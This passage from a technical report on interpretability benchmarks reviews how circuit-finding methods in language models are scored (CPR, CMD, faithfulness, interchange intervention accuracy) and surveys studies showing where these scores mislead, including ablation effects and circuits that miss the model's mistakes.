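Mueller and colleagues also tried attribution patching on components instead of connections, and ran EAP with two other ablations: mean ablation, and replacing activations with constants trained to degrade the model as little as possible. Random scores serve as the negative control.

### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness applies to one circuit at a time, and a method can usually raise it by keeping more connections. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarize the resulting curve in two ways:

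$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

Here *C*<sub>k</sub> is the method's circuit containing a fraction *k* of the connections, and *f* is its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and lower is better.

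Take two invented methods, measured at four sizes:

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we join the points with straight lines, A's CPR is the area under its curve, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.06. A's distance from 1 at the four sizes is 1, 0, 0.4 and 0, so its CMD is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.26. B's CPR is 0.90 and its CMD is 0.10. A has the better CPR and B has the better CMD, though they differ only in that A's half-size circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

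*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests using CPR to find the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD to try to explain everything the model does, including its flaws. MIB also builds circuits differently for the two metrics, so a method's CPR and CMD can be measured on quite different circuits. For CPR, it keeps the connections with the highest scores, so those that hurt performance come last. For CMD, it keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

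Nobody knows the best achievable value of either score for a given model. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would give a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, but there may be no circuit with 0.1% of the connections that behaves like the whole model, and finding out would mean trying every subset of that size. A CMD of 0.05 could therefore be close to optimal or leave a lot of room for improvement. CPR also has no upper limit. EAP-IG-inputs gets 3.20 for IOI on Gemma, which means its circuits, averaged over all sizes, recover more than three times the full model's performance.

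Poor scores are easier to interpret. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole network would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the last two circuit sizes are 50% and 100% and the scores are computed with a straight line between them. Random circuits score close to these values, with CPRs of 0.25 to 0.32 and CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

One weakness of CMD is that it puts circuit size on a linear scale. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, point out that the range from 1% to 2% of the connections therefore counts no more than the range from 50% to 51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behavior. With MIB's ten sizes, a method whose circuits were useless up to 2% of the connections and perfect from 5% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as most of the leading methods get for IOI on GPT-2. A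 method can therefore get a very good CMD without identifying the few connections that matter most.

Averaging over prompts can also hide errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested a circuit with 1% of Gemma's connections on the ARC challenge set. The circuit gave the same answer as the model on 80.3% of the questions the model gets right but on only 54.4% of those it gets wrong. CMD compares average logit differences, so it can't show whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model, even though it is meant to cover the model's flaws.

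### Results on the pretrained models

EAP-IG-inputs does best overall. Its CMD ranges from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the ARC challenge set, both with Llama, and it scores far better than random circuits on every model-task pair. This is evidence that the method finds something about the models, though random circuits are a very weak baseline.

Scoring components instead of connections gives much worse results. Mueller and colleagues think this is because including a component means including all its outgoing connections, which uses up the budget quickly. They describe information flow routes as weaker than the attribution methods but still significantly better than random. This holds for most model-task pairs, but on three of the eleven the method has a worse CMD than random circuits, including 0.83 against 0.74 for IOI on Llama.

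Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench, perhaps only because the planted models had tiny gradients. On the pretrained models it is nearly as good as EAP-IG-inputs by CMD, averaging 0.075 against 0.068 (averages computed here from the published scores), and most of the difference comes from IOI on Qwen. But on CPR it falls well behind in most cases. For IOI on Qwen it scores 0.26, the same as a method that finds nothing, while EAP-IG-inputs scores 1.63. Both results make sense if plain EAP identifies fairly well which connections matter but often gets their sign wrong, since only the CPR circuits depend on the sign. So plain EAP does have a weakness on natural models, but it may not be the one that hurt it on InterpBench.

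Surprisingly, exact patching does not always score best, even though it measures directly what EAP and EAP-IG only estimate. It has the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scores 0.49 for IOI on Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is so slow. They also note that the effects of ablating connections one by one may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

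GPT-2's backup name movers, which compensate when the main name movers fail, are a clear case of this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference falls when each group's activations are replaced with those from the counterfactual. It fell by 0.74 for the backups and 0.14 for the main name movers, so the backups seemed more important. When they also held later heads at their normal values, so that nothing could compensate, the drop was 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups. Exact patching still has the best CMD on this model. This may again be due to the linear scale, since a circuit with a tenth of all connections has room for both groups and it hardly matters which ranks higher.

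### The shared task and later methods

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods in total to the circuit track. Two of the teams tried to combine existing scores or make better use of them.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of different methods, hoping that the methods' biases would cancel. They tested GPT-2 and Qwen on IOI, and only Qwen on the color questions. Their best entry averages plain EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a mask-learning method that starts from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. On the private test set, its mean CPR was 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs alone, while the mean CMD stayed at 0.03. Most of this gain seems to come from the mask-learning method, which reached 1.75 by itself, rather than from averaging. Averaging just the three EAP variants also gave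 1.59, because a loss on the color questions offset gains on IOI.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on ten resampled versions of the training data. They found that 9.1% of connections had scores that changed sign at least once for IOI on GPT-2, and 6.5% did for the color questions on Qwen. They then dropped connections whose average score was too uncertain. On the validation sets, this raised CPR in all six settings they tried, meaning the circuits favored the right answer more strongly, but it worsened CMD in four of them, meaning those circuits were less like the model. For IOI on Qwen, CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285.

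Nikankin and colleagues also report a result that is more troubling for the whole approach. The usual method builds a circuit greedily, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the best available connection. They replaced it with an exact optimization that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. This raised the totals considerably but barely changed faithfulness. If the scores were accurate and simply added up, a circuit with a much higher total should reproduce the model noticeably better. They conclude that the estimated scores differ from the connections' real importance.

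The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Its CMD for IOI was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen, much like exact patching. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on which score is used. Small differences in their results call for some caution, since the teams' scores come from the private test, while the baseline figures match the public-test scores in the original MIB paper.

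Researchers continued to use MIB in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied RelP, a modified way of computing gradients, to Llama and got the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports results comparable to EAP and EAP-IG. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method learns which sets of components have large effects when patched together. On the public test set, it got a better CMD than the released circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another recent method. None of this work shows whether a better CMD means that a method has found more of the true circuit, which remains the main uncertainty about the benchmark.

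### Do the planted and pretrained models agree?

MIB's planted IOI model is a small transformer with six layers of four heads each. Mueller and colleagues score methods on it by AUROC, which makes it possible to put the two kinds of score side by side on the same task:

| Method | AUROC, planted model (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
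| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Mask learning | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, resampling | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Components, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Components, plain | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
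| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact patching ranks last on the planted model but first on GPT-2. Its AUROC on the planted model is 0.28, well below the 0.44 of random scores. EAP with mean ablation does better than EAP with resampling on the planted model, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73, but much worse on GPT-2, where its CMD is 0.29 against 0.03 (lower is better).

The Spearman rank correlation between scores on the planted model and scores on GPT-2 is 0.12, computed for this report over the eleven rows with tied scores sharing a rank. Identical rankings would give 1, and unrelated ones around 0. Taken at face value, how well a method recovers a known circuit barely predicts how well it does on GPT-2.

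But that correlation is fragile. Without exact patching, it is 0.50 over the remaining ten rows. With Qwen in place of GPT-2, it is 0.69 over all eleven rows. The correlation between GPT-2 and Qwen, two natural models with the same task and the same score, is only 0.60, so the planted model predicts the ranking on Qwen about as well as GPT-2 does. These correlations were also calculated for this report. With eleven rows, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and several of the rows are variants of one method. The large disagreement is specifically between the planted model and GPT-2, and much of it is due to exact patching.

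What remains could have several innocent explanations, the most obvious being that there is only one planted model. Random scores should get an AUROC of 0.5 on average but got 0.44, so a gap of 0.05 between two versions of EAP may be noise. Results on this model also differ from results on other planted models. On Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks, ACDC, which intervenes on connections directly as exact patching does, beat plain EAP by a wide margin. On MIB's model, exact patching comes last and plain EAP slightly beats EAP-IG-inputs. More planted models would help, but they are hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used Gupta and colleagues' training procedure on 30 candidate tasks and kept only the 8 resulting models that passed a check.

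Exact patching also used fewer examples, which could explain its poor CMD on Qwen but is a weak explanation for its AUROC of 0.28. Too little data makes a ranking noisier, and a noisy ranking should drift towards 0.5. A score well below that means the ranking is informative but inverted, since reversing it would give 0.72. A problem with signs could cause this, for instance if the planted connections tended to get negative scores and so ended up at the bottom. The plain component method also scores well below 0.5, at 0.30. Until someone finds the cause, the 0.28 is poor evidence that exact patching can't find circuits.

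AUROC and CMD also measure different things, so the two scores could differ on a single network even if every method worked as intended. AUROC depends on the rank of every planted connection, including minor ones, while CMD depends on the output of whole circuits, mostly large ones. A method can do well on CMD even if it includes some connections that do nothing, and it can miss one of two redundant connections without hurting its score.

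The last explanation is that MIB's scoring on pretrained models favors methods that find circuits using the same replacements as the scoring. MIB always ablates by resampling from the fixed counterfactuals, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected methods that do the same to score better for this reason. The results for EAP fit this explanation well. On GPT-2, switching EAP from resampling to means or learned constants raises its CMD about tenfold. On the planted model, where the answer key doesn't depend on the ablation used at test time, the same switch makes no clear difference.

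The advantage is defensible if the counterfactual defines the task, because a method that uses means then targets the circuit for a slightly different task and should score lower. But in that case MIB can show only that resampling finds better circuits when resampling is also used to score them, not that it finds better circuits in general. Scoring the same circuits again with mean ablation would show how much of the gap depends on using the same ablation for both steps. A mismatch between ablations can't fully explain the results for information flow routes, which never ablates anything. It ties with EAP-IG-inputs at 0.71 on the planted model, but gets 0.42 on GPT-2 and 0.69 on Qwen.

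Measuring the CMD of exact patching on the planted model could separate these explanations and would take fairly little compute. The published results give only an AUROC for that model. If exact patching also had an excellent CMD there, the conflict would be between the two scores, and a good CMD on GPT-2 would be weak evidence that a method had found the right connections. If its CMD were as poor as its AUROC, the scores would agree, and the conflict would have to come from a difference between the planted model and GPT-2.

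## A test of whether faithfulness scores prefer the better circuit

MIB ranks circuit finders by the faithfulness of their circuits, and several finders use a similar score to choose which connections to keep. Both uses assume that when two circuits have the same number of connections, the one with the higher score is the better account of the model. Geng and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2026. They collected pairs of equal-sized circuits and checked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts.

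### The right circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues had already given reasons for doubt. They compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used quite the same ablation method. When they re-scored the IOI circuit, cutting connections gave much higher scores than cutting whole heads, and resampling whole heads gave lower scores than replacing them with means. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the means. The variant closest to what Wang and colleagues claim about the model cuts specific connections at specific words, and its median score was well above 100%.

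These problems remain even when the mechanism is known. One example is `frac_prevs`, the compiled program that computes the fraction of x's so far. Its attention head averages over the current and earlier positions, so it needs position information, which it gets from a direct connection to the input. This information is the same for every input, so resampling the connection replaces it with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation erases the information and breaks the model. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

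An earlier study used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing three circuit-finding methods that rely on resampling, and none of them fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the correct answer instead and had all three methods score connections, and all three then recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Two scores for each circuit

Geng and colleagues used fourteen tasks. For four of them, people had already published circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, completing an acronym, and filling in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation (the docstring task). The other ten use InterpBench networks, which have planted circuits.

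They first made rival circuits without a circuit finder, by removing some parts of the published or planted circuit at random and adding the same number from outside it. The IOI circuit has 963 connections in their representation, and they replaced between 1 and 722 of them, with 30 random draws at each of six levels.

Each circuit then gets two scores. The first is faithfulness, which they measure on 100 validation prompts by comparing probabilities instead of logits:

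$$F_a(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{S,a}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *p*<sub>M</sub> is the full model's probability for each possible answer to prompt *x*, and *p*<sub>S,a</sub> is the probability from circuit *S* when ablation *a* replaces everything outside the circuit. *F* is 0 for a perfect match and otherwise negative.

The second score, *Q*, is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model, including the model's wrong answers. On the year task, any later year counts. *Q* always uses resampling, whichever ablation *F* uses.

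Faithfulness misranks a pair if the circuit with the higher *Q* has the lower *F*. Suppose circuit A gives the model's answer on 99% of the held-out prompts and circuit B on 96%, but *F* is −0.15 for A and −0.10 for B. Anyone choosing by faithfulness would pick B, which agrees with the model 3 percentage points less often than A.

### How often the scores disagree

Based on the published counts for the pretrained models, faithfulness scores misranked 5.7% of pairs of edited circuits under resampling, 15.5% under mean ablation and 32.1% under zero ablation. The median loss in a misranked pair was 1 point under resampling, 3 under mean ablation and 14 under zero ablation. The test used no circuit finder, so a poor search can't have caused the misrankings.

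Geng and colleagues then ran four circuit finders: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the version of subnetwork probing that masks connections. They ran each one 30 times per task on different prompts, and compared only circuits that the same method found for the same task. The first two rows of the table give the rates they report. The next two rows leave out pairs with exactly equal *Q*. Geng and colleagues include these pairs in the total, although they cannot count as misranked.

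| Circuits from four finders | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, pairs misranked | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| InterpBench, pairs misranked | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| Pretrained models, without ties | 21.3% | 32.6% | 48.8% |
| InterpBench, without ties | 14.0% | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Pretrained models, median loss in points | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| InterpBench, median loss in points | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

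Faithfulness appears much less reliable on pretrained models than on planted ones, which would be a problem for anyone who checks methods on InterpBench. Part of this gap comes from ties on *Q*, which make up 38% of the InterpBench pairs and 15% of the others. Excluding ties narrows the gap under all three ablations. Under zero ablation it nearly disappears, because the score does little better than chance on either kind of model. Geng and colleagues don't attribute the difference to model type alone, since the tasks and circuits also differ.

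Changing the faithfulness formula hardly helps. On the pretrained models under resampling, a score based on logit differences misranks 16.4% of pairs, and one based on probability differences misranks 17.6%.

### How much of this is faithfulness failing?

The misranking rate under resampling overstates the problem, because most of the misranked pairs differ little in quality. Only 36 of the 959 pairs lose 5 points or more, and the median loss is 0.67 points. Each of the 100 held-out prompts runs with three different replacement prompts, so on most of the pretrained tasks *Q* is a count out of 300 and the median loss is two answers. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference, so a single answer is enough to make one circuit "better", and another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order of many of these pairs. EAP-IG has the highest misranking rate under resampling, 24.4%, probably because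 its circuits are so similar in quality (they average 98.1% on IOI and 99.7% on the year task).

*F* and *Q* also measure slightly different things. A circuit can match the model's probabilities closely on nearly every prompt and still give a different answer on two prompts where the model's top answers are nearly tied. Some disagreement would therefore remain even with unlimited prompts, without either score being faulty. MIB also scores by resampling, so a small difference in its faithfulness scores is poor evidence that one circuit is better. The resampling results give much less reason to distrust large differences.

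The mean and zero figures are harder to interpret because the two scores use different ablations. In `frac_prevs`, including the position connection would improve a circuit's zero-ablation score but not its *Q*. If a circuit without the connection did slightly better on *Q*, Geng and colleagues would call the zero-ablation ranking a mistake, while Miller and colleagues would say that the two scores measure performance on different tasks. Part of the 41.2% therefore reflects the earlier finding about ablations, and using *Q* to judge any comparison gives resampling a built-in advantage.

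*Q* also doesn't measure whether a circuit contains the right mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In one of InterpBench's networks, circuits with three quarters of the planted connections replaced still gave the model's answer 90% of the time on average, compared with 97% for the planted circuit. On all ten networks, the circuits from EAP-IG had an average *Q* at least as high as the planted circuit's.

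In three of those networks, every EAP-IG circuit had a higher *Q* than the planted one. Zero-ablation faithfulness scored the planted circuit higher in all 85 comparisons, so all 85 count as misrankings. But if the planted circuit is the right answer, faithfulness ranked the circuits correctly each time, and the error was in *Q*.

This result may not show a flaw in *Q*. To run a planted circuit as a set of connections, Geng and colleagues had to keep every connection leaving its components, which in one network raised the number of connections from 30 to 587. Many of these may have no effect. If so, a rival circuit of the same size could contain everything that matters in the planted one, plus some of the outside components whose small effects Gupta and colleagues found to add up.

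Other cases are clearer. For one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues compared the planted circuit with 30 versions that had three quarters of its connections replaced. The planted circuit gave the model's answer 99.9% of the time and the damaged versions about 11%, yet all 30 damaged versions had higher faithfulness scores under zero ablation. Under mean ablation and resampling, the planted circuit scored higher every time. This is strong evidence against using zero ablation on these networks, and it fits Gupta and colleagues' own finding that zeros disrupt them. Across all ten networks, resampling and *Q* favored different circuits in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons between a planted circuit and an edited one, and never when the gap was 5 points or more.

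Zero ablation can rank circuits more accurately than mean ablation, though. It misranked 3.9% of comparisons between the published IOI circuit and edited versions of it, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

A cleaner test for the planted networks would have been to count how many of the planted connections each circuit contains, which measures quality without ablation.

### Altered inputs as the cause

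Geng and colleagues blame context distortion, their term for the way ablation alters the inputs to the parts a circuit keeps. In a circuit for the apple sentence, for example, a name mover might get part of its input from that sentence and part from a sentence about other people. A circuit that happens to perform well on such mixtures can score higher even if it is a worse description of how the model normally works.

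*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates a method from 2025 that trains transformers with mostly zero weights and then prunes them to a small circuit for one task. Some of the units that remained after pruning functioned differently than they had in the original model. One responded to female names in the pruned network but to male names in the original. In another circuit, an attention head attended equally to all words, though in the original model it attends mainly to the name.

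The same pruning also found a circuit for a negative control, which is worrying. The control was a nonsense task in which the network has to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

One cause seems to be that the network rescales the total signal before the output. Pruning shrinks the signal, the rescaling compensates, and a contribution that was minor in the full model becomes decisive. When the replication fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. These circuits came from a search that directly rewarded good performance under ablation, so the search could favor circuits that benefit from the altered conditions. There is less room for this when people find circuits by hand.

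To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits from the circuit finders' outputs. The circuits in each pair differed in *Q* by at least half a point, and faithfulness misranked them on both sets of prompts. The researchers left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals for the same prompt on some of the connections outside them. If this made faithfulness favor the circuit with the higher *Q* on the validation prompts, they restored the signals on the same connections for the held-out prompts.

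This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that involved resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, where a group is all the connections outside the circuit that feed into one component. The typical repair at that level restored one group, with 17 connections.

The number is impressive, but the experiment lacks its most important control. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls and report no test of how often the same search would overturn a *correct* ranking. The search made up to 50 attempts per pair and counted any attempt that worked on both sets of prompts as a success. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing a close pair, 50 attempts would reverse 99.5% of such pairs. Real attempts are not independent, and the held-out prompts rule out flukes that depend on particular sentences. But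 restoring signals could still reorder circuits with similar scores regardless of which is better.

An easy check would be to take 100 correctly ranked pairs with similar gaps in faithfulness and search in the same way for restorations that make the ranking wrong. If only 10 flipped, the 96 would be good evidence that distortion caused the original errors, but if 90 flipped, the 96 would be very weak evidence.

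Two other details weaken the result. First, Geng and colleagues point out that restored signals can carry information the circuit would never have computed itself, and at the highest level the search restored 80% of the groups. Second, in at least four of the repaired cases, the planted circuit had the lower *Q*, so the "repair" made the score prefer an EAP-IG circuit to the known answer.

It is well established that ablation changes what the remaining parts compute, and the restoration test shows that rankings are sensitive to this change. It is still unknown how many of the misrankings this change causes.

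### The mistakes an average leaves out

*Q* counts the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, but GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on IOI. It picks the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts, so a set of 100 prompts contains about one mistake. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts without explaining any of the model's mistakes.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, from September 2026 and partly by the same researchers, therefore scores the two kinds of prompt separately. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956. It gives the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gives the correct answer on the other 84.8% of the model's mistakes. The circuit accounts well for how GPT-2 small succeeds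 but leaves out most of what makes the model fail.

An average faithfulness score can hide even more disagreement on a harder task. The published docstring circuit has an almost perfect faithfulness of 1.017 under mean ablation, but it gives the model's answer on only about 62% of prompts. The model gets about 65% of the prompts right, and the circuit matches it on 77.1% of those and 35.8% of the rest. The circuit's average logit difference is still close to the model's because prompts on which the circuit is too confident cancel those on which it isn't confident enough. Earlier, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which circuits do worst, and found that the IOI and docstring circuits diverge from the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks.

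A circuit could disagree with the model more often on the model's mistakes simply because mistakes tend to have small margins, which any small disturbance can reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tests this by pairing each mistake with a correct answer that the model preferred by a similarly small margin. On IOI, the gap remains, with the circuit agreeing with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the mistakes. The gap disappears on some of MIB's science questions. A circuit with 2% of Llama's connections agrees with the model on 80.0% of all the challenge questions the model gets right, but on only 46.7% of those with small margins. That is lower than its 54.9% agreement on mistakes, so small margins seem to fully explain the gap for that circuit.

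These results also depend on the choice of ablation. With resampling, the IOI circuit reproduces 40.6% of the model's mistakes instead of 15.2%, while its faithfulness falls to 0.644. Much of the improvement is probably because the circuit is wrong more often in general, since its agreement on the model's correct answers drops to 91.2%. Geng and colleagues measured 99.0% agreement for the published IOI circuit, also under resampling. They cut connections instead of whole heads and used a narrower set of sentences, which may explain the difference.

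The researchers then searched for what the IOI circuit was missing. The circuit keeps each of its 26 heads only at a particular word, and the search added 63 more head-and-word combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. This experiment has the kind of control that the restoration test lacks. Random additions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, and shifting the circuit's output toward the repeated name reproduced 20%.

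Some of the missing heads carry information about the object being given. In one example, Courtney gives Sara a bone, and GPT-2 small wrongly answers "Courtney". For the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, the researchers changed only what the added heads read from the object's position, replacing it with the values for "snack". The circuit switched to the right name in 107 cases. Most of this effect runs through the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. The published circuit included those heads but left out one of their inputs. Nobody knows yet which property of the object matters.

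Whether the published circuit should have included these heads depends on its purpose. Adding them more than triples the circuit's size to explain errors on fewer than 1% of prompts, so it may be reasonable to leave them out when explaining how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name. But they are needed to predict when the model will fail, and you can't tell that from a faithfulness of 0.956.

### Proposed remedies

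*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends measuring agreement between the circuit and the model at several circuit sizes, and reporting it separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. It also recommends reporting the number of prompts of each kind and the ablation used. When there are more than two possible answers, the circuit should have to give the same wrong answer as the model to count as agreeing. The researchers consider this test necessary but not sufficient.

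This check is easy to run and would have exposed the problem with the IOI circuit years ago. The share of mistakes reproduced has to be reported alongside agreement on correct answers, because a circuit can reproduce more of the model's mistakes just by making more mistakes itself. When the researchers gave mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Computing the replacement signals from prompts that the model gets wrong also reproduced more mistakes, but simply shifting the output toward the repeated name did at least as well.

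Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe exactly how they ablate, to match the ablation to the claim (a circuit made of connections should be tested by cutting connections), and to report the worst case as well as the average. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) offers software that reports several checks instead of one score. This shows where the checks disagree, but researchers still have to decide which check fits the claim.

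Geng and colleagues suggest that future methods should record which outside signals a circuit depends on and test whether the sources of those signals belong in the circuit. They do not offer a replacement for faithfulness, and they consider it an open problem how to isolate a circuit without changing the conditions it works under.

A comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* proposes a more concrete test, which is to ablate random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary picks to do as much harm as possible. When all the outside parts are ablated at once, a search can choose what to leave out of the circuit so that the damage cancels. If those parts don't matter, the output should stay the same whichever of them are missing. The adversary needs limits, because otherwise it can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.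 The commenter's group makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't tailor the noise to each one.

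## Matching a hypothesized algorithm to a model's activations

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what those parts compute. Two researchers could agree on all 26 heads of the IOI circuit and still disagree about what information the heads pass to each other. Causal abstraction tests claims about what the parts compute. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, proposes which part of the activations holds each variable, and tests the match with interchange interventions.

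MIB's second track compares methods with this test. Mueller and colleagues supply the algorithm, and each method has to locate a given variable in the model.

### Carrying the one

For two-digit addition, the algorithm is the one taught in school. It adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, they add up to 7, so the carry is 0.

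In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the algorithm outputs 32. The experimenter then gives the model "17+25=", replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values on "30+47=", and checks whether the model also outputs 32. If it still outputs 42, the replaced activations probably don't affect the answer here. If it outputs 77, they probably hold the whole answer and not just the carry.

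Written as a formula, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[H_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b) = N_{\Pi\leftarrow\Pi(c)}(b)\big]$$

*D* is the set of input pairs, each with a base *b* and a second input *c*. *H* is the algorithm and *N* is the network. *X* is the variable, Π is the set of features that supposedly hold it, and *X*(*c*) and Π(*c*) are their values on *c*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

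How good a score is depends on the pairs of sums tested. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and in about half of those the carry is the same in both sums, so the answer should not change. The other half are designed pairs like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, which have the same tens digits but different carries. Setting the carry in 17 + 75 to 0 should give 82, but 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so copying activations that hold the whole answer would pass this test too. If all the designed pairs follow this pattern, an intervention that does nothing scores about 25%, and one that copies the second sum's whole answer scores about 50%. A score has to be well above 50% to be good evidence of a carry variable.

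Mueller and colleagues leave out any pair of inputs if the model gets either one wrong, so a high score is not evidence of how the model makes mistakes.

### Searching for a variable

The carry could be a single number among a layer's activations, or it could be a direction that involves many of them.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, looks for directions. The user chooses a layer, a token and a number of directions, and DAS starts with random directions at right angles to each other. For each pair of inputs, it replaces the base's activations along those directions with the second input's, leaves everything else alone, and lets the model finish. With one direction *v* of length 1, the new activation is

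$$a' = a_b + \big((a_c - a_b)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where *a*<sub>b</sub> and *a*<sub>c</sub> are the activations on the two inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, but not the model, to make the model's answers match the algorithm's more often. The final score comes from pairs that DAS did not train on.

Masking starts with a fixed list of features and learns which to swap, again by training on the algorithm's answers. Mueller and colleagues tried three lists: the raw dimensions of the activations, their principal components (the directions along which they vary most), and the features of publicly released SAEs. The SAEs weren't trained to find the carry, so masking their features can succeed only if those features already separate it from other information. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation vector.

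The benchmark also includes other kinds of variable. For the color questions, the hypothesized algorithm first finds which of the four positions holds the right answer, then looks up the letter there. Some pairs of questions differ in both position and letters, so swapping the position should produce a different letter from swapping the answer letter itself. RAVEL is a set of prompts about cities. Swapping the variable for a city's country should change the model's answer about the country but not about the continent. Half of these tests require no change, so an intervention that does nothing scores about 50%.

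The table gives the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Answer position, color questions (Llama) | City's country (Llama) | Carry (Gemma) | Carry (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 78 (93) | 54 (61) | 31 (37) | 52 (66) |
| Mask over raw dimensions | 57 (66) | 52 (61) | 33 (45) | 52 (64) |
| Mask over principal components | 65 (76) | 51 (57) | 33 (45) | 47 (61) |
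| Mask over SAE features | 56 (66) | 51 (55) | 32 (46) | 41 (60) |
| Whole vector | 49 (69) | 48 (53) | 30 (36) | 35 (46) |

DAS has the best average for nearly every variable in the track, as expected, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm's answers to build its features. On the tasks scored by IIA, Mueller and colleagues compared SAE features with raw dimensions 16 times. SAE features had a lower average score in 14 comparisons, tied in one, and scored one point higher in the other. Both used the same masking procedure, so training an SAE gave no benefit for finding these variables. The SAEs may still contain useful features for concepts that nobody tested.

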